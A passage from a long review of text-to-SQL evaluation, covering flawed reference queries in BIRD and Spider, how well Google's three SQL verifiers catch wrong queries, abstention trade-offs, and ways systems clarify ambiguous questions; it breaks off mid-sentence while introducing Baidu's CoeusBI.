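The two-point fall of OpenSearch-SQL is weak evidence by itself. On the problems that the researchers corrected, it gained 10 correct answers and lost 14, which should have lowered its score by four points. CHESS gained 26 and lost 4, which should have raised its score by 22 points, but it rose by 19. These differences of two and three points must come from the unchanged problems, probably because the systems wrote different queries the second time. Variation of that size could explain the fall of OpenSearch-SQL, but not the rise of CHESS.

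In the longer paper, Jin and colleagues extend the test to 16 systems. After the corrections, an average of 16.4 answers per system changed from wrong to right and 8.0 from right to wrong. Twelve systems scored higher and four scored lower, with some moving nine places in the ranking. Not all of these changes reveal an earlier scoring mistake, because some came from reworded questions that the systems had to answer again.

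### When correction lowers the scores

Yang and colleagues had found the opposite overall effect a year earlier. When they corrected the Spider test set and BIRD's development set, the scores of all six models they tested fell by 5.6 to 23.9 percentage points.

The tool SQLDriller first asks a language model for ten varied queries that might answer a question. An equivalence checker compares these with the reference query and looks for counterexamples, which are small sets of rows on which the queries return different results. A language model then reads the question and works out the answer from the rows in each counterexample, without using SQL. The query that agrees with these answers most often becomes the suggested correction. The language model got 91 per cent of these answers right on Spider and 83 per cent on BIRD, so four students with SQL experience also reviewed every problem by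 hand.

One example question asks for the name of each aircraft and how many flights it completes. The reference uses an inner join, which leaves out any aircraft without flights. More than 150 problems in Spider's training set contain this mistake. Yang and colleagues gave ten similar questions to three leading models trained on Spider, and every model wrote the inner join every time. After the researchers retrained the models on corrected examples, the models could write the correct query.

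The test set contained the same mistake, so models scored points for repeating it. The score of one model, RESDSQL, fell from 76.2 to 52.3 per cent after correction, and 103 of the scoring mistakes for that model concerned the type of join. Some of that drop depends on how the questions are interpreted. The phrase "each aircraft" suggests that a plane with no flights belongs in the list, but some questions of this type are less clear.

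Zhu and Choi provide the most direct evidence that models learn mistakes from references. They trained the open-weight model Kimi K2.6 twice with the same method. Compared with no extra training, training on BIRD's original problems lowered its score on the corrected Mini-Dev by five to seven points, while training on about 2,500 problems that experts had corrected raised it by five to seven points. They also found that a model trained on uncorrected data used DISTINCT correctly in only five of 30 problems that need it.

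This may explain why correcting the reference answers raises some systems' scores and lowers others'. The scores of OpenSearch-SQL and CodeS both fell. OpenSearch-SQL retrieves examples from BIRD's training set to include in its prompts, and CodeS was trained on such data. But OmniSQL was also trained on it, and its score rose.

### Right results from wrong queries

A wrong query can also pass because the test data are too sparse to expose it, even when the reference is correct. Sparse data can hide errors in the reference too. One BIRD question asks for the driver with the slowest third lap at the French Grand Prix. The database stores lap times as text, and the reference sorts them as text, so it would rank a lap of 11 minutes as faster than one of two minutes. No lap in the original data exposed the error. Jin and colleagues added an invented lap of 11 minutes so that sorting them as text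 and sorting them by duration would give different answers, and made similar additions for five other problems.

Kim, Jeon and colleagues (2025), in *FLEX*, measured how often execution accuracy disagrees with expert judgment. They took 200 queries that two systems had written for BIRD, half of which returned results that matched the reference. Three SQL experts judged whether each query answered its question. The experts rejected 21 of the 100 matching queries and accepted 17 of the 100 that didn't match.

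Zhu and Choi got an even higher figure with an equivalence checker. During training, the checker found a counterexample for an average of 32.8 per cent of the queries whose results matched the reference. In one case, the reference query averaged the totals of a customer's orders, while the generated query averaged the prices of individual items. The customer had only ever bought one item at a time, so the two averages were equal. Some counterexamples may involve data that would never occur in practice, such as the dog aged 2,147,483,648 that a checker used by Yang and colleagues once produced.

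### What this does to a stated error rate

The experts' judgements allow a rough correction to one of the figures in the previous section. GPT-4o scored 55.87 per cent on BIRD's development set, about the same as the two systems that Kim and colleagues tested. If the experts' 21 and 17 per cent applied to GPT-4o as well, 1,000 questions would divide like this:

| | Right, according to experts | Wrong, according to experts |
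|---|---|---|
| **Result matches the reference (559)** | 442 | 117 |
| **Result differs (441)** | 75 | 366 |

The benchmark would report 441 errors and the experts 483. The totals are fairly close only because the two kinds of scoring mistake partly cancel out. The benchmark would count nearly a quarter of the real errors as correct answers.

The direction of the overall bias is uncertain. Kim and colleagues also built an automatic judge, a language model that is given the question, the schema and both queries. It agreed with the experts more closely than execution accuracy did, and it raised the scores of 50 systems by an average of 2.6 points. A sample of 200 queries is too small to show whether a particular system's score should be corrected up or down.

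The problem is more serious for verifiers. In this rough calculation, execution accuracy has a false acceptance rate of 24 per cent and a false rejection rate of 15 per cent. ErrorLLM, the error detector in the previous section, had the same rates when it was scored against execution accuracy. Execution accuracy is therefore too error-prone to measure how good such a detector is.

Wrong reference answers do less to weaken the finding that almost all wrong queries run without an error message. A query that crashes can't match any reference result, so reclassifying the queries that do run changes the total number of errors but adds none that produce an error message.

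### Experts make these errors too

The faulty references remained despite extensive checking. Eleven undergraduates wrote most of Spider, and its creators spent 450 hours reviewing it. For BIRD, two annotators worked independently on each problem before an expert reviewed it. The Spider 2.0 team corrected 45 per cent of its examples in a first round of validation and 5 per cent in a second.

Zhu and Choi had experts correct BIRD training problems using a detailed checklist that covered ties, duplicates and missing values. A second expert still rejected 16.2 per cent of the first corrections, and some problems needed four rounds. An AI reviewer could not replace the second expert because it found only a quarter of all the errors, although about 91 per cent of those it reported were real. The audit of Mini-Dev may also have missed some errors, because it used a similar reviewer to choose most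 of the problems that people read.

BIRD's human score of 92.96 per cent measures how often people's answers matched the reference answers in a hidden test set. If those references are as unreliable as the public ones, people must have made many of the same mistakes as the annotators, or read ambiguous questions the same way, to score so high.

### Replies and corrected benchmarks

BIRD's creators have revised their data several times. In September 2023 they announced on the benchmark's website, *A Big Bench for Large-Scale Database Grounded Text-to-SQLs*, that they had checked the whole development set and "fixed all errors that we found". In November 2025 they announced another revision, after five doctoral researchers led a review of every problem (BIRD, 2025). They thanked Arcwise and other critics, argued that some ambiguity is unavoidable in natural language, and promised a new test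 in which models can ask for clarification. The 52.8 per cent figure refers to the first version of Mini-Dev, which BIRD updated in July 2025.

In October 2025, the Spider 2.0 team updated its reference queries, and XLANG Lab repaired the scoring software and refreshed the leaderboard. The error rates of 66.1 and 62.8 per cent therefore apply to older references than those used for the current scores. Scoring errors can also come from databases whose contents change over time and from differences between database engines, according to Emergence AI's *Spider2 Under the Microscope*.

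On the corrected editions of Mini-Dev, the best model that Zhu and Choi trained scored 93 to 94 per cent. They read all of its remaining failures and attributed 69 per cent to questions with more than one valid reading. The rest were the model's own mistakes, most often a missing filter, such as one that excludes NULLs. By that count, the model was at fault on about 2 per cent of the questions. But Zhu and Choi didn't inspect the answers that matched the reference, and a wrong query can match by coincidence.

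If a user meant one reading of an ambiguous question and the model chose another, the result is still a silent error, even if the model's choice was reasonable.

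## Google's test of three ways to verify SQL

In everyday use there is no reference query to compare against, so a verifier has only the question, the schema and the query. Alrashed and colleagues at Google compared three such verifiers in the 2026 volume of the *Proceedings of the VLDB Endowment*, a database journal. The strictest combination of them caught 64 per cent of the wrong queries but also rejected about a third of the correct ones.

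### How the three verifiers work

All three methods use Gemini 2.5 Pro, which Google released in 2025. Each starts a new conversation with the model, so that the reasoning behind a mistake can't lead the model to accept it.

*Direct critique* is the simplest method. The model receives the question, the schema and the query, and replies that the query is correct or incorrect. The researchers used this method as the baseline because many existing systems include a similar step. They took their prompt from an earlier project, TrustSQL.

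The *round-trip check* translates the query back into English. In the first call, the model receives the query and the schema and writes the question that the query answers. The call leaves out the user's question because a model that knew it might describe what the query was supposed to do. A second call compares the model's question with the user's and scores their similarity from 1 to 5. The verifier accepts a score of 4 or 5.

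The *invented-data check*, which the paper calls synthetic execution, works like a programmer's unit test. The model makes up a few small databases that fit the schema and predicts the right answer to the question for each one. It can start with an answer and build data around it, or start with the data and work out the answer. An ordinary database engine then runs the query on each database, and the verifier compares the result with the prediction.

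This method assumes that finding an answer in a handful of rows is easier for a model than writing flawless SQL. Invented rows are more suitable than real data because a production database is often too large for the model to read, and a random sample may contain nothing relevant to the question. Invented rows can also deliberately include awkward cases, such as NULLs, zeros and duplicates.

### What each verifier can see

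The shop's NOT IN query, which returns nothing as soon as one guest order exists, shows the advantage of running the query. A round-trip check would probably accept it, because in English it reads as "List the customers with no order in 2025". Direct critique could catch the error if the model recalls how SQL treats NULL and applies the rule here. The invented-data check doesn't need the model to know the rule, because the database engine applies it. This check catches the error only if at least one invented order lacks a customer number, since the query then returns an empty list where the prediction has names.

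The round-trip check is better at catching a missing filter. Suppose the user asks for revenue from orders in 2025 and the query leaves out the year. The back-translation won't include 2025, so it will clearly differ from the user's request. The invented-data check would miss the error if all the invented orders were from 2025.

Direct critique has an advantage when a query looks for the wrong spelling of a value. A query that searches for "Female" in a column that contains only "F" and "M" matches no rows. Its back-translation would still sound right, and the query would work on invented data if the model had written "Female" in full there. In direct critique, the model sees the query alongside the schema's example values, so it can spot the mismatch.

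### The test set and the error rates

A fair test needs wrong queries that resemble real mistakes, since random errors are too easy to reject. To get them, the researchers had an existing SQL-writing system answer the questions in BIRD, Spider and KaggleDBQA, a smaller benchmark built on eight databases from the data-science site Kaggle. They labelled each query by execution accuracy, which counted 41 per cent of the queries as wrong on BIRD, 17 per cent on Spider and 43 per cent on KaggleDBQA. The test also included the benchmarks' own reference queries, labelled as correct.

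| Verifier | False acceptance rate | False rejection rate | Model calls | Average time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Direct critique | 77.5% | 6.2% | 1 | 8 s |
| Round-trip check | 65.8% | 15.8% | 2 | 41 s |
| Invented-data check | 59.5% | 16.9% | 2 | 51 s |
| Round-trip and invented-data | 40.2% | 30.5% | 4 | 93 s |
| All three | 36.4% | 32.6% | 5 | 101 s |

In the last two rows, every verifier has to accept the query. The times in those rows are the sum of the verifiers' individual times, so running them in parallel would shorten the wait but not reduce the total computation. The invented-data check processes at least 13 times as much text as direct critique.

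Direct critique rarely interrupts the user, but it accepts more than three-quarters of the wrong queries. Each added verifier can catch more errors but can also reject more correct queries. Small changes to the prompt also affect this tradeoff. When the researchers added worked examples to the round-trip prompt, false rejections fell to 12.7 per cent, but false acceptances rose to 71.5 per cent.

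### What happens to 1,000 queries

Suppose a model writes 1,000 queries and 400 are wrong, which is close to the error rate on BIRD. The user sees a query's result only if the query passes both the round-trip check and the invented-data check.

| | Both accept | At least one rejects |
|---|---|---|
| **Query is correct (600)** | 417 | 183 |
| **Query is wrong (400)** | 161 | 239 |

Of the 578 results that reach the user, 161 (28 per cent) are wrong, compared with 40 per cent without the checks. Of the 422 rejected queries, 183 are correct, so only 57 per cent of rejected queries are actually wrong. Checking the queries one after another would take about 26 hours.

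If a better model got only 100 of the 1,000 queries wrong, and the checks performed at the same rates, they would accept about 666 queries, of which about 40, or 6 per cent, would be wrong. They would also reject about 275 correct queries to catch 60 wrong ones. The real result would probably be worse, because Alrashed and colleagues expect future models' mistakes to be subtler than those in their test set.

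### Which errors pass

The researchers read 40 queries that the round-trip and invented-data checks had judged together, ten each of correct queries accepted, correct queries rejected, wrong queries accepted and wrong queries rejected. The sample is too small for percentages, but a few faults recurred among the wrong queries that were accepted. Some left out a column the user had asked for. One, for example, filtered by lap time but didn't display the lap times. Others loosened a condition, for instance by replacing AND with OR, or left out a necessary join.

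Such errors can survive a test that runs the query. A missing column shows up only if the predicted answer contains it. A loosened condition, such as OR in place of AND, shows up only if some invented row meets one of the two requirements but not the other. If the user wants customers who live in Berlin *and* ordered this year, AND and OR give the same result on a database in which every Berliner ordered this year and nobody else did. The researchers acknowledge that their method doesn't guarantee that the invented data will include such boundary cases, and that covering all of them for every query would take too much computing.

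The correct queries that the checks rejected often computed the answer in an unusual way. One used the function MAX to find a maximum, while the reference query sorted the rows and took the first. Others excluded empty values although the question hadn't mentioned them.

### Do the verifiers make the same mistakes?

Combining verifiers helps most when they fail on different queries. If the round-trip and invented-data checks erred independently, both would accept 39 per cent of wrong queries (0.658 × 0.595), and at least one would reject 30.0 per cent of correct queries. The measured figures are 40 and 30.5 per cent.

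The paper also suggests that the two checks complement each other, because almost no correct query fails both. Its text puts that share mostly below 1 per cent, but its results table gives 4.0 per cent, which is higher than the 2.7 per cent expected if the checks were independent. It is therefore safer to conclude only that the checks are nearly independent.

Direct critique overlaps more with the round-trip check than the invented-data check does. In the paper's results on selective answering, users would get a wrong answer to about 19 per cent of all questions with the round-trip check alone, 16 per cent with direct critique added, and 11 per cent with the invented-data check added instead. This makes sense, since direct critique and the round-trip check both depend on a model's reading of the SQL, while the invented-data check gets its result from a database engine.

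All three methods still depend on one model's interpretation of the question. If Gemini interprets an ambiguous question differently than the user intended, that mistake can make it misjudge the back-translation and predict the wrong answer.

### The audit of the reference queries

The error rates above are noisy because the labels came from execution accuracy. The invented-data check rejected 1,067 reference queries, and Alrashed and colleagues found that these rejections were often correct. They split the rejected references into two groups by the check's result on the generated query for the same question, then drew 15 from each group in each of the three benchmarks and judged all 90 by hand.

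| Generated query for the same question | References rejected | Faulty in sample | Estimated faulty | 99% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accepted | 358 | 43 of 45 | 345 | 260–356 |
| Also rejected | 709 | 20 of 45 | 329 | 149–519 |
| **Total** | **1,067** | **63 of 90** | **674** | **359–910** |

The figure in the sample is 70 per cent, but the group with fewer faults is twice as large as the other, so the weighted estimate is 63 per cent. The interval runs from 34 to 85 per cent because there are so few references per group.

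The audit doesn't establish the broader claim in the paper's abstract that over two-thirds of "generator failures" stem from flawed benchmark labels. It sampled reference queries that the invented-data check had rejected, not generated queries that counted as wrong under execution accuracy. The two-thirds figure fits only the unweighted results for the 90 sampled references.

The count of 63 also includes problems other than wrong SQL. In 42 of the 90 cases, the reference query itself was wrong. For example, the reference query for a question about acres burned in North Carolina selected the state "NY". In another 19 cases, the question was ambiguous. For example, the "most popular" state in terms of commodities distribution could mean the one with the most records or the one with the largest volume of goods.

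The verifier was at fault in 25 cases. Sometimes its predicted answer used an entity's ID where the query returned a name, or included a column that nobody had requested. In one invented database of superheroes, a height of −1 meant "unknown" and distorted the average height.

The first row of the table is the most useful to anyone who maintains a benchmark. It covers cases where the check rejects the reference but accepts a generated query, which almost certainly means that the reference is faulty or the question is ambiguous. Searching for these cases takes little effort, but it misses any faulty reference that the check accepts. The search suggests about 349 faults in BIRD's development set, or 23 per cent, fewer than audits found when they looked for errors across whole problem sets.

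The researchers used the audit to correct their estimates of the invented-data check's error rates. The estimated false rejection rate fell from 16.9 to about 4.2 per cent (99 per cent interval 1.8 to 8.6), and the estimated false acceptance rate fell from 59.5 to about 41.2 per cent (32.5 to 49.8). At the corrected rates, this check alone would accept 165 wrong queries and 575 right ones from the 1,000 above, so 22 per cent of the accepted queries would be wrong.

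These corrected rates make the check look much more useful, but the researchers were judging their own verifier's rejections and counted a rejection as justified when the question was ambiguous. They give no corrected rates for the other verifiers or the combinations, so the 28 per cent figure for two checks together may be too high.

### Returning no answer

When a query is rejected, the system can abstain, telling the user that it has no reliable answer, rather than rewrite the query and risk a new error. Abstaining takes some of the user's time, but it makes a silent error visible, so the user can rephrase the question or ask an analyst.

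The published coverage and accuracy figures translate into the following outcomes for 1,000 questions, with the three benchmarks pooled.

| Verifier | Right answers | Wrong answers | No answer | Share of answers that are wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 730 | 270 | 0 | 27% |
| Direct critique | 684 | 211 | 105 | 24% |
| Round-trip check | 634 | 191 | 175 | 23% |
| Invented-data check | 574 | 148 | 278 | 21% |
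| Round-trip and invented-data | 507 | 111 | 382 | 18% |
| All three | 492 | 100 | 408 | 17% |

Whether using all three verifiers together is worthwhile depends on how harmful a wrong answer is. The paper uses a score that adds one point for a right answer, subtracts X points for a wrong one and gives nothing for an abstention. With X = 1, the system scores 0.459 per question without a verifier and 0.392 with all three. With X = 2, it scores 0.189 without a verifier and 0.292 with all three. The scores are equal when X is about 1.4, so using all three is worthwhile even when a wrong answer is only moderately worse than a missing one.

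Alrashed and colleagues mention X = 10 as a setting for high-stakes use. The system with all three verifiers gave 492 right answers and 100 wrong ones, so its score is already slightly negative at X = 5, where one wrong answer cancels out five right ones. A system that never answers would score better.

Other research on abstention points to similar limits. In Richardson's *What Predicts Correctness in Text-to-SQL?* (2026), GPT-4o-mini, a small, older model, answered 45 per cent of 800 BIRD questions correctly. When the system used a combination of warning signs, including verdicts from two stronger models, to decide when to abstain, it answered 27 per cent of the questions and got 24 per cent of those answers wrong. Lowering the error rate to 14 per cent meant answering only 9 per cent of the questions.

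#### A promised error rate

A company might prefer to choose an acceptable level of risk in advance. With conformal risk control, a developer measures errors on labelled questions and picks a confidence threshold that should keep wrong answers below, say, 10 per cent of all questions. The guarantee depends on the labels being right.

In *Certified Against Which Oracle?*, Liu, Qiao and colleagues (2026) had several SQL models each write 50 queries per question for 508 questions from a variant of Spider. The system grouped queries that returned the same result and used the size of the largest group as its measure of confidence. The researchers set a confidence threshold meant to limit the risk of error to 10 per cent, using the benchmark's single database to label answers. Two SQL experts, who could not see those labels, then judged the answers of two of the models. By their verdicts, the actual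 risk was 20.0 per cent for one model and 17.2 per cent for the other.

Alrashed and colleagues recommend that future benchmarks compare each query with the reference on several databases. This exposes queries that match by coincidence, but it can't correct a faulty reference. The experts judged only about 37 and 36 per cent of the answers that failed this stricter test to be wrong, along with 18 and 15 per cent of those that passed it. Klopfenstein, He and colleagues (2025), in *SPOTIT*, use formal verification to search for a database on which a generated query and its reference give different results. In a sample of 50 generated queries, they too found the reference at fault more often than the model, according to Liu and colleagues.

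### Later verifiers and newer models

Google's three verifiers shared one model, but disagreement between judges from different companies may be more informative. Richardson asked GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet 4.6 how likely each query was to be correct, and the correlation between their scores was only 0.43. Each model ranked a random correct query above a random wrong one about 77 or 78 per cent of the time, and the two together did so 82 per cent of the time. Ranking queries by agreement among eight attempts by the model that wrote the SQL was right 67.5 per cent of the time at best. Ranking them by whether they ran and returned any rows was right 50 per cent of the time, the same as guessing, as one would expect if most errors are silent.

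#### Trained verifiers

A small model trained to recognise wrong queries would be cheaper to run than repeated calls to a large one. Richardson trained several on labelled queries, and they ranked pairs of queries correctly 77 to 80 per cent of the time on databases seen in training. On unfamiliar databases, accuracy fell to about 66 per cent, and neither a larger model nor more varied training data closed the gap. A company that always queries the same database, and has labelled examples from it, could still benefit from such a model.

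TraceSQL is a trained verifier that also gives reasons for its decisions. Language models and a program that parses the SQL fill in 67 features of each question and query, such as whether the question's time period is clear and whether the query uses DISTINCT. A small classifier then uses these features to decide whether the query is correct. In *TraceSQL*, Shukla, Banerjee and colleagues (2026) report that it judged 62 per cent of 1,521 generated queries correctly on unfamiliar databases, compared with 57 per cent for GradeSQL-7B, an older trained verifier. Both accepted only 60 to 63 per cent of BIRD's reference queries. Faulty references explain some of those rejections, but a verifier that rejects nearly four in ten reference queries would be hard to use.

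#### Rules

Fixed rules make the opposite kind of mistake and let wrong answers through. The analytics agent in *Business Truth, not SQL Accuracy* (2026) runs each query through rules written for the company's data. For example, the rules reject forbidden joins and check that the query covers the requested period and applies a business measure's filters. They rejected none of 140 queries known to be correct, but 14 of the 86 answers that passed in one test were wrong, as were 8 of the 24 that passed in another. All stages of the check also use the same definitions of the company's measures, so a mistake in those definitions can get past every stage.

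#### Better-aimed invented data

Google's invented-data check doesn't ensure that the data will expose an error. A system called DPC tries to invent data on which competing queries disagree. It has a model write several queries for the question, runs them on the real database, and groups those that return the same result. It then takes one query from each of the two largest groups. A model invents a small database and revises it until the two queries return different results or it runs out of attempts. The model then writes a Python program to answer the question on that database, and DPC picks the query whose result is closer to the program's.

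The gains are small. In *DPC*, Li, Ou and colleagues (2026) report that the method raised GPT-5's score on 500 BIRD questions from 49.4 per cent with majority voting to 51.2 per cent, and DeepSeek-V3.2's from 51.2 to 53.4 per cent. With a smaller model, DPC chose the right query in 21 per cent of the cases where a wrong result had outvoted a right one, but it also overturned 3 per cent of correct majorities.

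Its main limit is that it always picks one of the queries and never abstains. For more than 40 per cent of the questions, none of GPT-5's five attempts matched the reference, so any choice among them would have been marked wrong. The method also needs a disagreement between attempts to build its database, and there is none if they all share the same mistake.

The round-trip check has had a similarly modest effect when used to trigger repairs. In *GBV-SQL* (Chen, Wang and colleagues, 2025), a model explains the query in English, compares the explanation with the question and corrects the query if they differ. Removing this step lowers the system's score on BIRD from 63.2 to 61.8 per cent.

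#### A 2026 model as judge

Claude Opus 5.5 is the newest model with published results of this kind. Han, Zhou and Yuan (2026), in *Reliability of Language-Model Judges for Quantitative Scientific Question Answering*, tested it on 755 questions about solar cells, such as what the median efficiency of a group of devices is. They generated the questions from templates and computed the answers from 45,441 device records, which avoids most of the labelling problems in BIRD and Spider. A small open model, Qwen3-14B, answered the questions using SQL and got 52.6 per cent right.

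| What the judge saw | Wrong answers accepted | Right answers rejected |
|---|---|---|
| Question and answer | 46.6% | about 16% |
| The same, with the queries, their results and related text | 26.0% | 24.2% |

Seeing the SQL let Claude catch errors that the answer alone would not show. One query computed a mean where the question asked for a median, and another used a loose text filter that mixed lead-free tin cells with cells containing both tin and lead. At these rates, if 400 of 1,000 answers were wrong, about 19 per cent of the accepted answers would be wrong. That is lower than the 28 per cent for Google's two checks, although the tests differ too much for a direct comparison.

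When the judge was shown the queries, it rated 52.2 per cent of the answers as correct. This was almost exactly the true share, but only because its false acceptances and false rejections nearly cancelled out. When Han and colleagues gave it the computed answer and the permitted margin of error, without the queries, it accepted only 0.8 per cent of the wrong answers.

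## Settling what a question means before the SQL is written

In Google's audit, the question about the "most popular" state could mean the state with the most records or the one with the largest volume of goods. No verifier can tell which query is right, because both fit the question. Only the person who asked knows which meaning was intended, so someone has to settle it, preferably before the model writes the SQL.

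Many of these choices are hard to notice. *Text-to-SQL Models Make Choices Without Saying So* (Xu, Lin and Ma, 2026) discusses a request for the "average rental price per day" of films. Suppose one film costs $6 for two days and another costs $6 for six days. Averaging the daily prices ($3 and $1) gives $2, but dividing the average price ($6) by the average rental period (four days) gives $1.50. All four models in the study averaged the daily prices. Two mentioned that there was a choice, and only Claude Sonnet 5.5 also gave the other figure.

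Xu and colleagues built 204 tests of this kind. Each has one ambiguous request and two specific requests that each spell out one meaning. They prompted the models to state their assumptions and to add SQL for any other reasonable reading. The models answered 80 to 98 per cent of the specific requests correctly, so they could usually compute either figure. The table covers only the tests in which a model got both specific requests right.

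| Model | Returned both readings for the open request |
|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 58% |
| GPT-6 Sol | 48% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 31% |
| GPT-6 Luna | 15% |

Ties were the hardest ambiguity to get models to report. When a request for a top ten didn't specify how to handle items tied for tenth place, no model returned both interpretations in more than one of 22 tests.

Benchmarks do little to discourage this. *ARCS* (2026) points out that BIRD and Spider 2.0 assume each question has a single meaning. Yet Xu and colleagues found that the answers to 156 questions in BIRD's development set, one in ten, change under another reading. One question asks how many accounts in North Bohemia have made a transaction with a certain bank. BIRD's answer is 2,260, which counts an account once for every matching transaction. Counting each account only once gives 55.

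### Having people read the query

The simplest remedy is to show people the SQL and let them judge whether it matches what they meant. For *Natural Language Interfaces for Databases* (2025), Ipeirotis and Zheng recruited 20 analysts and graduate students who knew SQL. Ten used a commercial tool built on GPT-4o that wrote queries for them to check and edit. The other ten wrote their own queries in an ordinary editor. Both groups answered the same 12 BIRD questions, with hints that named the relevant columns and removed most of the ambiguity.

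| | Generated SQL | SQL written by hand |
|---|---|---|
| Correct answers | 55 of 120 (46%) | 77 of 120 (64%) |
| Wrong answers that ran and looked plausible | 34 | 26 |
| Other wrong answers | 31 | 17 |
| Average time per question | 418 s | 629 s |

The difference in accuracy could be due to chance (p = 0.08), and it shrinks to 14 points without one participant whose tool kept timing out. But even people who could read SQL submitted silent errors on 28 per cent of the questions when they used the tool. The study can't show how many errors they caught, because the tool didn't record the unedited SQL.

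One question was "How many authors are named Adam?" Four of the ten people using the tool submitted a query that searched for "Adam" anywhere in the name. That query also counted names like Douglas Adams and returned 39 instead of 21.

Satisfaction was a poor guide to correctness. Among the 11 participants with usable think-aloud recordings, people using the tool made a positive remark during 23 tasks and got 10 of those wrong. People writing SQL by hand made a positive remark during 75 tasks and got 26 of those wrong, about the same share as when they made none.

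#### Explanations instead of SQL

Older studies tested whether explanations make errors easier to find. *Insights into Natural Language Database Query Errors* (2024) compared three aids for finding and repairing mistakes. According to Ipeirotis and Zheng, none of the three (a step-by-step explanation, a diagram and a dialogue) made people significantly faster or more accurate than editing the SQL directly. Participants still preferred the step-by-step explanation.

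SQLucid is a tool that links each part of an explanation to the question and the query. In a study of 30 people, Ipeirotis and Zheng report, users completed 85 per cent of tasks correctly with SQLucid, compared with 56 and 67 per cent with two older tools. They also rated their confidence at 6.4 out of 7, compared with 3.8 and 5.3. These averages don't show how confident users were in the 15 per cent of tasks they got wrong, so we can't tell whether a clear explanation also makes people trust a wrong query.

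An explanation can also repeat the ambiguity. If it describes the film query as computing "the average rental price per day", the user has no reason to object. It has to name the choice, for example by stating that the query averages each film's daily price. Even then, the user has to read it carefully every time, which takes back some of the time that the tool saves. (AutoCedar, a system for access policies, asks people to approve much smaller statements.)

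### Having the system ask

If the system asks what the user means, the user doesn't have to work out from the SQL which meaning it chose, but the system must first recognise that the question has more than one possible meaning. *ABISS* (Sullutrone, Sala and colleagues, 2026) tested nine open models and Claude Haiku 5.5 on this.

Each ambiguous question in the benchmark has two possible meanings. The benchmark normally poses it twice, and the simulated user intends a different meaning each time. The tested model can ask up to three clarifying questions before it must answer. Three of the tested models also play the user. They vote on whether a clarifying question addresses the ambiguity, and if they decide it does, one of them replies using a hidden note about the intended meaning.

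The table shows the average accuracy of the ten models on ambiguous questions, using databases from BIRD and Spider.

| Condition | BIRD databases | Spider databases |
|---|---|---|
| The model must answer at once | 20.3% | 24.8% |
| It may ask, and judges for itself whether the question is ambiguous | 53.7% | 68.0% |
| It may ask, and the prompt names the type of ambiguity | 64.6% | 78.9% |
| The prompt states the intended meaning | 72.4% | 84.6% |

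The figure in the first row is low partly because a single answer can normally satisfy only one of the two users. Once a model had received a relevant reply, its SQL was nearly as accurate as when it had the meaning from the start. Most of the loss in accuracy came from conversations in which the model produced no clarifying question.

The models classified about half of the ambiguous questions as answerable, and they asked for clarification in only 15 per cent of those conversations. When the prompt named the type of ambiguity, they asked in 80 per cent. The two models that classified questions best were especially unlikely to ask after a wrong classification. Claude Haiku 5.5 asked in 3 per cent of such cases and Qwen3.8-Flash in 0.8 per cent.

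Models also tend to make the same guess. For questions where at least five models each favoured one reading without asking for clarification, 94 per cent of those models favoured the same reading. Agreement between several models is therefore weak evidence that they have understood the user.

#### Asking useful questions

*BIRD-INTERACT* (Huo, Xu and colleagues, 2025) is a harder benchmark that tests whether models can ask the right questions over a longer conversation. It makes 600 database tasks ambiguous, for instance by using a vague phrase or deleting a definition from the documentation. Each task has about four ambiguities on average, and the model gets a follow-up request only after solving the first part. In the version with a fixed conversation format, the model may ask one question per ambiguity plus three more.

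Ordinary user simulators gave away parts of the answer, so Huo and colleagues added a safeguard. Before the simulator replies, a language model classifies each question as about a known ambiguity, about another reasonable detail, or out of bounds. Ordinary simulators mishandled up to 67.4 per cent of the out-of-bounds questions, and the new design reduced this to 2.7 per cent in the best case.

In the fixed format, GPT-5 solved the first part of 14.5 per cent of the tasks, the lowest of the seven models, and both parts of 8.7 per cent. The best model, Gemini 2.5 Pro, solved 25.0 and 16.3 per cent. GPT-5's score rose considerably when the researchers gave it the clarifications two other models had obtained, so its own questions partly explain its low score. In a freer format, where models could also explore the database themselves, GPT-5 came first with 29.2 and 17.0 per cent. These models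 date from 2025. The tasks also require difficult SQL, so the scores don't measure clarification alone.

Both benchmarks probably make asking the user for clarification look easier than it is. The simulated users in ABISS know exactly what they mean and never give a vague or mistaken reply. A real user who asks for the average rental price per day may never have considered that it can be computed in two ways.

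#### Asking less often

Each clarifying question interrupts the user, so a system that asks about everything becomes tiresome. Xu and colleagues report that, among commercial products, Snowflake's Cortex Analyst declines to answer questions it classifies as ambiguous and suggests alternatives, while Databricks' Genie asks for clarification only where the people who set it up have told it to.

*AskWise* (Liang, Mei and Fan, 2026) proposes asking the user to choose between readings of a question only when the choice changes the answer. In the paper's example, a shop has completed orders worth $100 and a pending order with no recorded amount. SQL's SUM skips missing values, so revenue is $100 whether or not pending orders count. If the missing amount turns out to be $50, the two readings give $150 and $100, and it becomes worth asking whether pending orders count. AskWise runs the competing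 queries on several possible versions of the data. It asks about a choice only after finding two runs that differ only in that choice and give different answers.

Liang and colleagues tested AskWise on 120 simulated sales tasks, each with four open choices. A system that asked about all four wasted 79 per cent of its questions on choices that made no difference. AskWise averaged less than one question per task and always reached the right answer, but it needed about 13 query runs per task. A system that asked nothing and ran one query was wrong in 580 of 1,920 trials. AskWise's perfect score depends on the simulation, in which the user's meaning is always among the candidates.

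Skipping a clarifying question because the possible readings give the same result today can also lead to a silent error later, when the data changes. Liang and colleagues took pairs of competing queries from another benchmark and swapped two values in one column of the data. For 424 of 1,206 pairs, the results agreed before the swap and differed after it. This risk may not matter for a one-off question, but it does for a query that feeds a weekly report.

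#### Showing both answers

A system can also answer every reading it finds instead of interrupting the user to ask. Xu and colleagues propose a method in which a first model call lists the possible meanings and separate calls then write a query for each. The user sees one answer, with the others as alternatives. In a simulated conversation, this took 35 to 41 fewer user turns per 100 requests than asking. It used about three model calls per request and was no less accurate on clear requests.

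Even with Sonnet 5.5 and GPT-6 Sol, the method still missed a reading in 37 per cent of the open requests from the 204 tests. A user who sees only one answer may assume that the request had only one reading.

A system can also introduce an error when it uses the user's reply. Many systems merge the original request and the user's choice into a new question. When Xu and colleagues copied this approach, the models' accuracy on the intended readings was 8.5 to 10.5 percentage points lower than when the researchers kept the request word for word and added the choice as a single clause. The rewritten question usually preserved the choice but lost something else, such as a formula or a join. Because the user has just settled the meaning, they have little reason to suspect that another part of the request has changed.

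### Fixing definitions in advance

If a company has one official definition of "active user", asking each person what they mean by it is wasteful. Many business tools therefore have a semantic layer, a central set of definitions for measures such as revenue. A model chooses from these definitions instead of inventing a formula for each question.

CoeusBI, a system that the Chinese internet company Baidu uses for its own data, goes further and takes the writing of the final SQL away from the model. Lian, Li and colleagues (2026), in *CoeusBI*, describe how it works:
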